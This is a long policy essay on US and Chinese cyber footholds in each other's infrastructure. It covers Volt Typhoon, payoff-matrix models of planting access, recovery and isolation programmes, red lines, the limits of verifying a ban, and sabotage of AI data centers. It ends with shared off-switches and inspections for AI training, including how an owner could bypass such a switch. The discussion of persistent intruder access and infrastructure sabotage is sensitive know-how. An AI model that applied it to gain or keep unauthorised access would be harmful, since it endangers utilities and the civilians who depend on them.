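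The report about the Pentagon and AI companies gave China another grievance. Beijing promised "necessary protective measures", according to the OECD's *China Raises Concerns Over US Plans for AI-Powered Cyber Operations* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents. The phrase could mean better firewalls or more footholds in the United States.

The general accusation is believable because American doctrine calls for this kind of access. There is much less public evidence for the specific allegations than for the American case on Volt Typhoon, which includes a long technical advisory and the findings of several private companies.

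### Who is copying whom

| Year | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | The Pentagon defines the work of preparing cyberattacks | |
| 2012 | Obama signs Directive 20; American hackers are probing Russia's grid | |
| 2013 | Snowden leaks the directive | Military texts discuss attacks on civilian networks |
| 2016 | | A military expert recommends leaving back doors in peacetime, for deterrence |
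| 2018 | Commanders get a freer hand | |
| 2019 | The press reports American code in Russia's grid | Approximate date of the earliest known Volt Typhoon intrusions |

Given these dates, China might have copied the United States. Chinese cyber security scholars often cite Snowden's leaks as evidence of their country's vulnerability, and Chinese military experts have noticed that American doctrine includes preparing attacks in advance. But a military textbook published in 2013 may well have been in progress before the leaks. Stuxnet had also been public since 2010, so Chinese planners could have learned the method from American operations without finding an American foothold. The public record doesn't show whether China was learning from a rival's success or reacting to a threat.

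The better example of one side reacting to the other involves the United States and Russia. In 2018 Washington accused Moscow of penetrating American energy networks, and a year later American officials described U.S. code in Russia's grid as a warning. But American probing of that grid had started by 2012, so Russian behavior may explain why the operation became more aggressive but is less likely to explain why it began.

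Ordinary military planning explains more of the record than reaction to a rival's footholds does. The United States wanted access in Iran because it might have to fight there. If it hacked the grid in Caracas, it did so to support a raid, not because Venezuela threatened the American grid. Directive 20 told agencies to choose targets by effectiveness and risk, a test that applies whether or not the other country has planted anything. A 2015 Chinese military book quoted by Buchanan and Cunningham says that an effective cyberattack needs "ample preparations" made in advance. Two militaries facing the same technical problem could reach this conclusion independently. Defenders of MAIM make the related argument that cyber commands need little excuse to prepare attacks.

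Spying can also gradually turn into preparation for sabotage. A 2013 Chinese military text says that someone can turn surveillance into an attack by pressing a key. The American operation in Russia's grid may have developed this way, since years passed between the first known probes and the reported planting of code. But another Chinese text warns that preparing an attack takes deeper reconnaissance and more secrecy than spying does. Spies might gain the first access without planning sabotage, but at some point a commander probably has to assign people to study the circuit breakers.

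Military planning therefore seems to best explain why both countries started planting access, with rivalry affecting how far they went. If China removed all its footholds, the Pentagon would still want access to Chinese networks in case of a war over Taiwan. China would want access to American networks for the same reason.

### When each side would hold back

Suppose each country must decide whether to plant access in the other's infrastructure, and each gets 0 if neither does. A country that plants access gains 3 in military options, net of the effort and the risk of exposure. A country whose rival plants access loses 5. Each cell lists the American payoff first.

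| | China holds back | China plants |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| **United States plants** | 3, −5 | −2, −2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by planting access whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. Planting gets the United States 3 rather than 0 if China holds back, and −2 rather than −5 if China plants. China faces the same payoffs, so both plant and each gets −2. Neither is reacting to the other, since each would plant even if it were certain the other would not.

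Now suppose that planting against a restrained rival is worth −1. The planter might have little use for the access, and its discovery could wreck a trade agreement. Both 3s in the table become −1s, and the other numbers stay the same. Each country would now hold back if it were sure of the other, but would still plant if it knew that the other had planted, because −2 is better than −5. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If *q* is the chance that the rival has planted, planting pays when

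−2*q* − (1 − *q*) > −5*q*

which is when *q* is above 25 percent. A government could sincerely prefer mutual restraint and still plant because it was only 70 percent sure of its rival.

Imitation matters much more in an assurance game, where each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, than in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side plants access regardless. The prisoner's dilemma seems to fit the United States and China better, since both militaries treat advance access as a normal requirement for a war they might fight. The assurance game may better describe countries that trade heavily and don't expect to fight each other.

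Repetition can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma, if each player can punish the other later. Suppose the countries play the first version every year, each year's payoffs count 90 percent as much as the previous year's, and a country that discovers planting responds by planting permanently. A secret planter gains 3 a year until discovery and loses 2 a year afterward. Secret planting is then worse than restraint only if the chance of discovery is above about 1 in 6 each year. Volt Typhoon remained secret for about four years, which would suggest a chance nearer 1 in 4. But that estimate comes from one case and leaves out undiscovered campaigns, which would lower it.

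Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, doubt that real governments could play this way. They cite the political scientist Robert Axelrod's 1980 experiment, in which the winning strategy for a repeated prisoner's dilemma was tit-for-tat, answering each move in kind. Tit-for-tat depends on knowing what the other player did, but Healey and Snyder expect rivals in cyberspace to see betrayals whatever the other side intended, and to regard their own intrusions as acceptable. One of their examples is Russia's interference in the 2016 US election. According to US intelligence, Putin acted partly because he believed Washington was behind the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records, and the Olympic doping scandal.

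### Footholds that nobody can count

Unlike missile silos, stolen passwords can't be counted in satellite photographs. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China has planted access, and that a search would find the access 30 percent of the time if it were there. A search that finds nothing lowers the estimate only to 41 percent, which is still above the 25 percent at which the United States would plant access of its own in the assurance game. It would take four independent searches that all find nothing to bring the estimate below 25 percent.

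Reassurance from the other side would not help much, because an intruder could break a promise to limit itself to spying. Even a country that had planted nothing could not prove that its agencies had no passwords to the other side's systems.

Chinese and American leaders have talked about intruders similarly. In 2016 Xi Jinping warned that a hidden intrusion could stay dormant for years and that China did not know "whether it was an enemy or a friend". A year earlier, after a Russian break-in at the Pentagon, Defense Secretary Ash Carter had said that nobody should be in American networks, whatever their motive. In 1998, during a confrontation with Iraq, American officials worried that intruders in military logistics networks might be able to stop a deployment, but investigators traced the break-in to three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor.

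Governments don't always assume the worst about an intrusion, though. The 2013 Chinese text that described how easily surveillance becomes attack also said that reconnaissance was unlikely to start a crisis, because every country did it. An official who takes that view might find an American foothold and see no need to respond. But an official who thinks every country already plants access also has little reason not to do the same.

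### Hostages on both sides

Some strategists hoped that mutual access would make both countries safer. Rosenzweig calls the idea "mutually assured disruption", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. It implies that the payoff table should show a positive value where both countries plant access, because the fear of blackouts prevents something worse.

Volt Typhoon is evidence against the idea that planted access stops the other side from planting its own. Whatever access the United States had, China still spent years inside American utilities. But the threat of a blackout in Beijing was supposed to prevent an attack on New York's power, and no known Chinese cyberattack has caused an American blackout. Rosenzweig accepts that Volt Typhoon could be China's version of the same deterrent, but doubts it because the intrusions were so extensive and because US agencies concluded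 that China was considering disruption in a conflict. A 2016 article by an expert at China's Academy of Military Science gives some support to the view that the access was meant to deter. It says that deterrence requires long reconnaissance of the rival's networks in peacetime, and recommends leaving back doors and dormant malicious code.

It is also unclear whether the United States ever had enough access to Chinese networks, held as leverage, for a fair test. In *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat*, Ferren argues that such access is scarce because the Great Firewall filters traffic at the border, the law requires operators to maintain security controls, and China increasingly makes its own technology. If so, the leverage was never mutual. In *The Cyber Gap*, Ferren, Segal and Doshi describe a widening asymmetry in China's favor. Secret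 American access might narrow it, but could not deter Beijing unless Beijing suspected that the access existed.

The peace between the two countries may have other causes. Moore and Goldstein (2025), in *Dominating the Digital Space*, think America's nuclear and conventional forces already deter most major destructive attacks, and find no evidence that the United States can deter hostile hacking below the level of armed conflict. That would explain both Volt Typhoon and the absence of blackouts, even if American footholds deter nothing.

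Footholds are also easier to remove than nuclear missiles, and each side may hope to clear the other's from its own networks while keeping its access to the other's. Mutual access might therefore discourage either side from causing a blackout in peacetime but do little to stabilize a crisis. Healey and Snyder think cyber capabilities have never been destructive enough for nuclear-style mutual deterrence, though they find such deterrence slightly more plausible as AI improves attacks.

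### Persistent engagement

Since 2018 the United States has followed a doctrine called persistent engagement, under which Cyber Command continuously tries to disrupt hostile hackers, often in foreign networks, before they reach American ones. Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett, the scholars most associated with the theory, argue that restraint makes little sense when rival hackers are always in contact. They expect each side to learn from repeated clashes what the other will tolerate, and they expect the resulting unspoken limits to make cyberspace more stable.

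Shutting down a hacker's server is different from planting code in a power grid, though one force may do both. The Internet Governance Project (2019) found the reported operation in Russia hard to reconcile with Cyber Command's stated aim of stability, unless the operation was meant to deter. A Russian engineer who found the code would have been even less able to tell which American doctrine it served.

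Healey and Snyder find little sign of the promised stability after eight years. They see no obvious fall in hostile activity, and the consequences of cyber campaigns have worsened. They also object that the theory has no clear test of failure, because it prescribes more forceful disruption whenever attacks continue. This criticism is strong, though attacks might have grown even faster without American disruption.

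They allow that unspoken limits could work if both sides wanted only a tolerable share of the benefits. But they think military and political leaders now often seek dominance, which gives the losing side a reason to take greater risks. They prefer political pressure, and credit it with a steep fall in Chinese theft of trade secrets after 2013. Ferren counters that China did not keep to the limit Washington tried to set on such theft in 2015.

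Moore and Goldstein would draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same years. They describe American operations as isolated missions with limited results and call for continuous campaigns that would also prepare US forces for war. They also want Washington to treat foreign access to its critical infrastructure like hidden explosives. By that standard, the access the United States had in Iran should be treated the same way.

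### The 2026 strategy

The White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) promises to use "the full suite" of defensive and offensive operations, give private companies incentives to disrupt hostile networks, and not confine American responses to cyberspace. It cites the Maduro raid as a warning to adversaries. It does not name China or say whether the United States will plant access in foreign infrastructure, so it is weak evidence of a new American buildup. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) found that all six of the strategy's main policy areas resembled earlier policy.

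Ferren criticized the strategy before its release on March 6 because he expected it to favor offense while the administration cut CISA's budget and staff. He argues that offensive operations have worked against Islamic State propaganda and ransomware gangs, but that China can replace contractors and networks faster than Americans can disrupt them. He also thinks Beijing considers planted access too important in a possible war to give up under threat of retaliation. After the release, he noted that the strategy had only four pages of substance.

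Ferren still supports some offensive operations. In September, he and his colleagues recommended more operations against Chinese hacking campaigns and the systems that support them, along with sanctions and stronger defenses. Such operations could make it harder for China to plant new footholds, without putting Chinese cities at risk. Rosenzweig raises the possibility of responding to Volt Typhoon more directly in kind, by threatening Chinese infrastructure on the same scale. If Ferren is right about why China plants access, that threat would give the United States more wartime options but would not persuade China to give up its access.

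### Access to AI data centers

The United States has more large AI data centers than China and is more vulnerable to a long loss of power, while China is more vulnerable to a long loss of chips. An American intruder would have to damage the chips themselves to exploit China's main shortage, but access to a Chinese power company might only let the intruder turn them off for a few hours. Matching China's access to utilities would therefore give Washington less leverage over Chinese AI than Beijing has over American AI.

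No government, company or researcher cited here has publicly documented sabotage access that either country planted in the other's AI data centers. Such access could easily exist without their knowing about it or disclosing it. The closest Chinese allegation concerns espionage. An unnamed expert told Feng that NightEagle, a hacking group he traced to the United States, had targeted Chinese companies working on AI and large language models, and had stolen one organization's emails for nearly a year. If this is true, the group could perhaps have used some of its access for sabotage, but the expert said its main purpose was to steal information.

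The 2026 strategy lists data centers among the infrastructure that the United States must secure, and separately promises to protect the equipment and models behind American AI. Both commitments are defensive, and a Chinese planner could not learn from them whether American operators had gained access to the data centers at Zhangbei.

AI could also change the incentives to plant access. If automated reconnaissance makes footholds much easier to obtain, the payoff from planting against a restrained rival might rise from a loss of 1 to a small gain. Two countries that would have held back if they trusted each other would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, and better assurances would no longer be enough to prevent planting. Better detection could instead discourage planting by raising the risk of exposure.

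## Removing, hardening against or banning planted access

A government that finds a rival's access in its utilities can remove the intruders, prepare to recover from an attack, threaten punishment or negotiate a ban. The United States has put most of its effort into removing intruders, and in 2026 it began to put more emphasis on recovery.

### Takedowns and searches

The court-ordered operation against the KV botnet had limited effect. The FBI deleted the malware from hundreds of American routers and blocked their contact with the devices that controlled them. But according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, restarting a router would undo the protection and leave the device open to reinfection. The intruders also kept the passwords they had stolen from utilities.

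The loss hurt the group for a while. SC Media's *Volt Typhoon fails to revive botnet after FBI takedown* describes an early, failed attempt to rebuild KV, but researchers warned that many outdated devices were still online and open to hijacking. The group also set up new servers, though Axios' *China's Volt Typhoon shows signs of returning* (2024) cites researchers who saw no traffic moving across them until September 2024. But by then the group was already using the relay chains that Lumen calls Silent Train. Part of KV survived too, as JDY, the botnet that passed 1,500 devices in June 2026, began as a cluster within KV, according to The Next Web.

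Silent Train is harder to attack because, as Lumen's Michael Horka told Kapko, "there isn’t one network to take down". The authorities can remove individual routers, but the operators can replace them in minutes.

In threat hunting, specialists search a victim's own computers for intruders and try to remove their footholds. Jen Easterly, then the director of CISA, said in 2024 that its teams had "found and eradicated" Volt Typhoon intrusions in several sectors. The Record's *New CISA initiative aims for critical infrastructure to operate offline during cyberattacks* reports that researchers have since said repeatedly that the hackers are still deep inside American infrastructure. Both can be true, because the group returns to the same organizations with credentials it has kept.

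The intruder's leverage depends on how fast each side works. If defenders take *D* months on average to find and remove an intruder, and the intruder takes *R* months to get back in, it has access for a fraction *D*/(*D* + *R*) of the time. With *D* at 12 and *R* at 3, that is 80 percent. Halving *D* to 6 lowers it only to 67 percent. If the utility also replaces its passwords and old equipment, so that getting back in takes 12 months, the figure falls to 33 percent. Finding and removing intruders faster therefore achieves rather little unless the utility also fixes how they got in.

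Small utilities may not manage even that. In the podcast *Can Chinese Cyber Operations Be Deterred, with Dakota Cary* (Lostri, Cary and Patja, 2024), Cary points out that municipal water companies would have to defend against Chinese military units with tens of thousands of people, and he doesn't expect them to be able to within a decade. AI may since have made it cheaper for small organizations to search for planted access, but it also helps attackers. Dragos found that a hacker used an AI model to break into a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, according to The Record.

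Eviction is safest in quiet times, since a sweep during a crisis can push an intruder to use its access before losing it.

### Running without the network

On May 5, 2026, CISA launched CI Fortify, a program that asks infrastructure operators to plan for attacks they fail to prevent. Operators should be able to isolate their vital control systems, running them without the internet, outside vendors or reliable telephone service, and to restore damaged systems while still cut off. According to SecurityWeek, the goal is to keep essential services going for weeks or even months. The Washington Times (2026) describes the program as partly a response to Volt Typhoon, though CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told The Record that it wasn't aimed at any particular country's hackers.

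A guide from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), written with international partners, explains how an operator can prepare to isolate its vital systems. The operator first identifies the systems and networks that its service can't run without. It then works out which customers it must not fail, such as a military base, and how many megawatts they need. Next it maps every connection to its vital systems and builds points where staff can cut those connections. In the guide's example, a fictional power transmission company starts by blocking remote workers from its control systems. If the threat grows, it blocks remote access from its own premises, then cuts the links to its office network, then the less important links to other control systems. Finally, it isolates its vital systems completely. The company decides in advance what will trigger each step.

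Isolation works well against the kind of access Volt Typhoon mostly has, because a stolen password is useless to someone who can't reach the login screen. It works less well against an implant that can act without instructions, as Stuxnet did when it damaged a plant that had no internet connection.

If isolation fails, staff may have to operate equipment by hand, as Ukrainian crews did in 2015 when they drove to substations and closed the breakers themselves. But a utility that has automated its substations may no longer have enough people who know how. The Australian guide warns that isolated systems also miss security updates, are harder to monitor from outside, and may be infected by malware that staff carry in on portable drives. In a widespread crisis, operators would compete for the same fuel, chemicals and repair engineers.

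CISA has asked equipment makers to remove technical barriers to isolation, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It is also assessing how well some operators would cope, but Andersen wouldn't tell reporters how many assessments it had done. So far, CI Fortify shows what the government wants from utilities but gives less evidence of whether they can do it.

### Why quick recovery weakens a threat

A utility that recovers quickly can take away much of an intruder's leverage without finding the intruder. In the earlier Taiwan example, a blackout that did four times as much harm as *V*, the value of defending Taiwan, deterred Washington if the sabotage had more than a 25 percent chance of success. Suppose that blackout lasts 30 days and the harm is proportional to its length.

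| Length of blackout | Harm as a multiple of *V* | Chance of success needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 4 | 25% |
| 15 days | 2 | 50% |
| 10 days | 1.33 | 75% |
| 7 days | 0.93 | No chance is high enough |

The intruder has the same access in every row. Real harm isn't proportional to the length of the outage, since a hospital could lose patients in the first few hours, and households might cope for two days but not for ten. An intruder still inside could strike again as soon as power returned. Recovery therefore has to include isolating systems or changing passwords, or the utility may have to recover several times.

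A government can also demonstrate resilience at less risk than planted access. A utility would lose very little by inviting foreign diplomats to watch it restart a substation by hand, but China might lose its access to the same substation if it demonstrated it.

In *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, a 2025 paper for the London think tank RUSI, Hurel and Mott accept that resilience can discourage attacks by denying attackers the effect they want. But they warn that a government that relied on resilience alone would leave the whole burden with the victims, and might embolden attackers who expected no political consequences. This is a good reason to combine resilience with other measures, but it doesn't justify delaying work on resilience.

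Data center operators can also shorten outages by keeping spare transformers on site. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival when it loses a transformer, and a replacement would take six months to arrive. Without a spare, the company would lose its whole lead, but with one that it can install in three weeks, it would keep most of it. Transformers are scarce, however, so companies that stockpile them leave fewer for cities.

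On-site power is another option, and Cary says the US military is trying to buy small nuclear reactors so that its bases don't depend on local utilities. The Australian guide recommends that nobody be able to control backup power or cooling from a less critical network. A company could probably keep a training run going with the site largely cut off from the outside world, but one that sells AI services over the internet would have to stay connected and could isolate only the power and cooling controls.

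### Whether AI data centers should be hard to attack

Quick recovery would also protect a project to build superintelligence, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of hardening. They compare fortified data centers to the missile defenses that the United States and the Soviet Union limited in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A country with good enough defenses might have felt safe to strike first. Similarly, a government that made its AI projects immune to sabotage might seem determined to finish them regardless of what anyone else thought. Even rumors of fortification could cause alarm, they say, so they want formal understandings against it.

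The argument that hardening would alarm rivals is convincing for extreme measures. Burying a data center would make it take an estimated three to five times as long to build and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Few companies would accept that to protect an ordinary business, so a rival could reasonably see it as a bid for dominance. A rival would have much less reason to be alarmed by offline backups or a separate network for the chillers, which a bank would want too. The comparison to a missile treaty also fails for these ordinary measures. Satellites could observe missile launchers and large radars, but no inspector could verify a company's promise to go without basic protections such as strong passwords.

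Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect security at leading AI projects to improve, partly because companies will use AI to find and fix flaws. They worry that if this hardening stopped cyberattacks and other sabotage from working, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone. A state might then fire at the wrong data center, especially if its rival had started to hide its most advanced work.

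Hardening against planted access would make sabotage less likely to succeed, but a determined rival would resort to violence more often. In the earlier example, planted access had a 60 percent chance of stopping a project, and missiles would succeed in 80 percent of the remaining cases. A rival determined to stop the project would need missiles 40 percent of the time, and its overall chance of success would be 92 percent. If hardening cut the chance for planted access to 10 percent, the rival would need missiles 90 percent of the time, and its overall chance of success would fall to 82 percent.

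That is a serious objection if the rival really would fire. If it wouldn't, hardening removes the only usable threat and the project goes ahead, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider dangerous. They can't say whether a race or a deterrence regime carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation. Their argument also applies only to projects that a rival might go to war to stop, so it isn't a reason to leave a data center that stores hospital records vulnerable to sabotage in a dispute over Taiwan.

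People who favor protection answer that weak security lets in criminals as well as foreign governments. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree, since they want AI companies to keep terrorists from stealing trained models. They could reply that a company can secure its models and leave its power and cooling exposed, which is technically possible because the models and the chillers are usually on different networks. But a criminal who can stop the chillers can demand a ransom, and nobody knows how to build a weakness that only a responsible government can use.

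The case for ordinary security therefore seems much stronger than the case against it. The case for it doesn't extend to bunkers, which mainly protect against missiles. Good security at a data center might push an attacker toward the substation outside, which may also serve a town. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centers far from cities to limit the harm to civilians. That would also limit the harm from sabotage if the site didn't share its power supply with civilians.

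### Red lines and punishment

Vish (2026) proposed in *Cyber Redlines and China* that Washington stop tolerating Chinese access to systems that have no value for espionage and could only be used to harm civilians. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published the proposal in May 2026, while President Trump was in Beijing to meet Xi Jinping. The intruders' presence would be enough to justify penalties, without proof that they meant harm. Vish wants penalties that are easy to turn on and off. Possibilities include stricter enforcement of the US law against imports made with Uyghur forced labor and more effort to intercept sanctioned oil bound for China.

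Leaving out intent is sensible, since investigators can seldom prove it. But the phrase "no value for espionage" raises much of the same problem, because Chinese officials could say that they only wanted to know how a naval base gets its water. A ban on access to specific equipment, such as the controllers of breakers and water pumps, would be easier to apply, but it would miss most of Volt Typhoon's known footholds, which were in office networks. Extending the ban to office networks would forbid a good deal of ordinary spying, which the United States also does. Vish doesn't discuss American access, though the code that the United States reportedly put in Russia's power grid would seem to fall under the same ban.

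Punishment also has to be likely. Vish recalls that President Biden warned Russia in 2021 against sheltering ransomware gangs, but that after Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States used its penalties to respond to the war instead. By 2023 ransomware attacks had surged again. Suppose the United States has a 25 percent chance of discovering planted access in a given year and, once it does, a 50 percent chance of imposing the penalty it promised. The penalty then has to be more than eight times the value of a year's access for the expected loss from planting it to exceed the gain. If punishment were certain after discovery, the threshold would be four times.

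Hurel and Mott doubt that cyber measures alone can deter pre-positioning. Patching one entry point doesn't stop an intruder from looking for another. Public condemnation can embolden the intruder, because governments call the practice unacceptable without treating it as illegal under international law. They still think growing disapproval might help establish a credible red line. They recommend long campaigns, tailored to each adversary, that combine diplomatic, economic, military and covert pressure. Their advice is reasonable but hard to test, since, as they acknowledge, it is difficult to show that any particular measure deterred anything.

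Cary is more pessimistic, arguing that Volt Typhoon exists to give Chinese leaders options, in the same way that armies build missiles without planning to fire them at once. Naming the hackers hasn't worked either. In leaked chats from iSoon, a Chinese hacking contractor, people bragged about American indictments. Cary would rather US analysts worked out when in a crisis China would decide to use its access, and tried to influence that decision.

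Deterring China from using its planted access looks like the better aim. Everyone can see a blackout, and Washington has repeatedly said it may use force in response to a cyberattack as serious as an armed attack. Making China give up access it already has would be compellence, which fails about two times in three even with stronger tools.

None of the accounts cited here reports that the May summit dealt with planted access, or that the AI dialogue agreed in September covers it. The two leaders may have discussed it privately, but any such discussion had no obvious effect, because Volt Typhoon was still building new relay chains in late October.

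### What a ban would have to cover

One of the 11 voluntary norms that a group of United Nations government experts agreed on in 2015 covers critical infrastructure. As Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm F* quotes it, a state should not conduct or knowingly support activity, contrary to its legal obligations, that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs" its service to the public. The norm would plainly cover a peacetime attack that blacked out a city, but on a natural reading it doesn't cover keeping a password for later use, because that neither damages nor impairs anything. It is also unclear whether the norm protects AI data centers, because each government decides which infrastructure is critical.

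The law behind the norm doesn't clearly forbid planted access either. *International Law and Cyberspace* (Visek, 2025) recounts a 2016 speech in which Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said that remote operations on devices in another country did not automatically violate international law, especially if they had little or no effect. Government lawyers were still studying the question of when such an operation violates sovereignty. That position leaves room for American operations, and China can take advantage of it too. CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, a legal exercise from a NATO-affiliated research center about an attack on a power grid, also raises the question of whether states have any separate duty to leave each other's critical infrastructure alone.

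The gap in the law also limits how states can respond. The European think tank interface points out that Volt Typhoon goes beyond political spying but stays below armed conflict, so its victims may be unwilling or legally unable to use coercive countermeasures. This is an argument for penalties like those on forced-labor goods, since a country can enforce its own import laws without showing that anyone broke international law.

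A useful ban would have to prohibit the access itself. For example, states could agree not to keep any means of controlling each other's civilian power and water systems in peacetime. They would then have to find out whether everyone had complied.

### Proving that access is gone

If China agreed to such a ban, it could give Washington a list of its footholds. The utilities could then close them, but American investigators could also learn from the list how Chinese operators work, which would put China's footholds in other countries at risk. Washington would have no way of knowing whether the list was complete. Inspectors can watch a crew cut up a missile, but if they watch an officer delete a file of passwords, there may still be another copy. To rule that out, they would have to search the computers of China's intelligence services, which no government would allow.

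Because the forbidden access leads into the victim's own networks, the victim can look for violations without anyone's permission, which arms inspectors usually cannot do. Suppose US investigators have a 20 percent chance of finding any given foothold in a year, and finding one doesn't affect their chance of finding another. If China secretly kept 20 footholds, the investigators would have only about a 1 percent chance of missing them all that year. If it kept three, the chance would be 51 percent.

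A ban might therefore limit how much access a state kept, but it could not remove the last few footholds, which would probably be the best ones. That limit could still be worthwhile, because a state with three footholds can't threaten a whole country's utilities or most individual data centers. But investigators would need to show that a foothold was new, or that China had kept it on purpose, and an intruder who deletes log entries makes both difficult. Without a way to confirm that the access was gone, Washington would also struggle to decide when to lift the penalties, which Vish wants to be easy to turn off.

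### Inspections and shared off-switches

States that want to restrain each other's AI projects could use open arrangements instead of hidden access. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, possibly by AI systems that would examine a data center's code and commands on site and report only whether it was building a forbidden model. Using AI inspectors is meant to keep inspections from revealing secrets, a risk that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also raise. But both governments would have to trust the AI inspector, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

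Inspections also can't stop a project by themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that an agreement would need strong enforcement, possibly through severe economic sanctions, and that few concrete proposals exist. They also expect progress in algorithms and chips to make big data centers less necessary over time. Inspectors who watched only the largest sites would then miss more and more.

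Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches, which would let states halt AI projects together, but they don't describe how one would work. In principle, a shared switch avoids most of the problems with planted access. Both sides would know it existed, so it could deter. They could test it, and a changed password would not disable it. It could shut down a training run after saving a checkpoint, without damaging the chips or cutting power to the neighborhood.

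The difficulty with a shared off switch is deciding who can press it. If both governments have to agree, the switch is no threat to a government that wants to continue, and would be useful mainly in an emergency that frightened both, such as a loss of control. If either government can press it alone, China could use it during a crisis over Taiwan, and the United States would have handed over the kind of leverage that Volt Typhoon's operators have spent years trying to gain in secret. The parties could reduce that danger by connecting the switch only to the computers that train the most advanced models, and not to those that serve hospitals, banks and the armed forces. But the owner would still control the building, and could bypass the switch or train its model somewhere without one. Shared switches would therefore need inspections, and probably more trust than the two governments have now.
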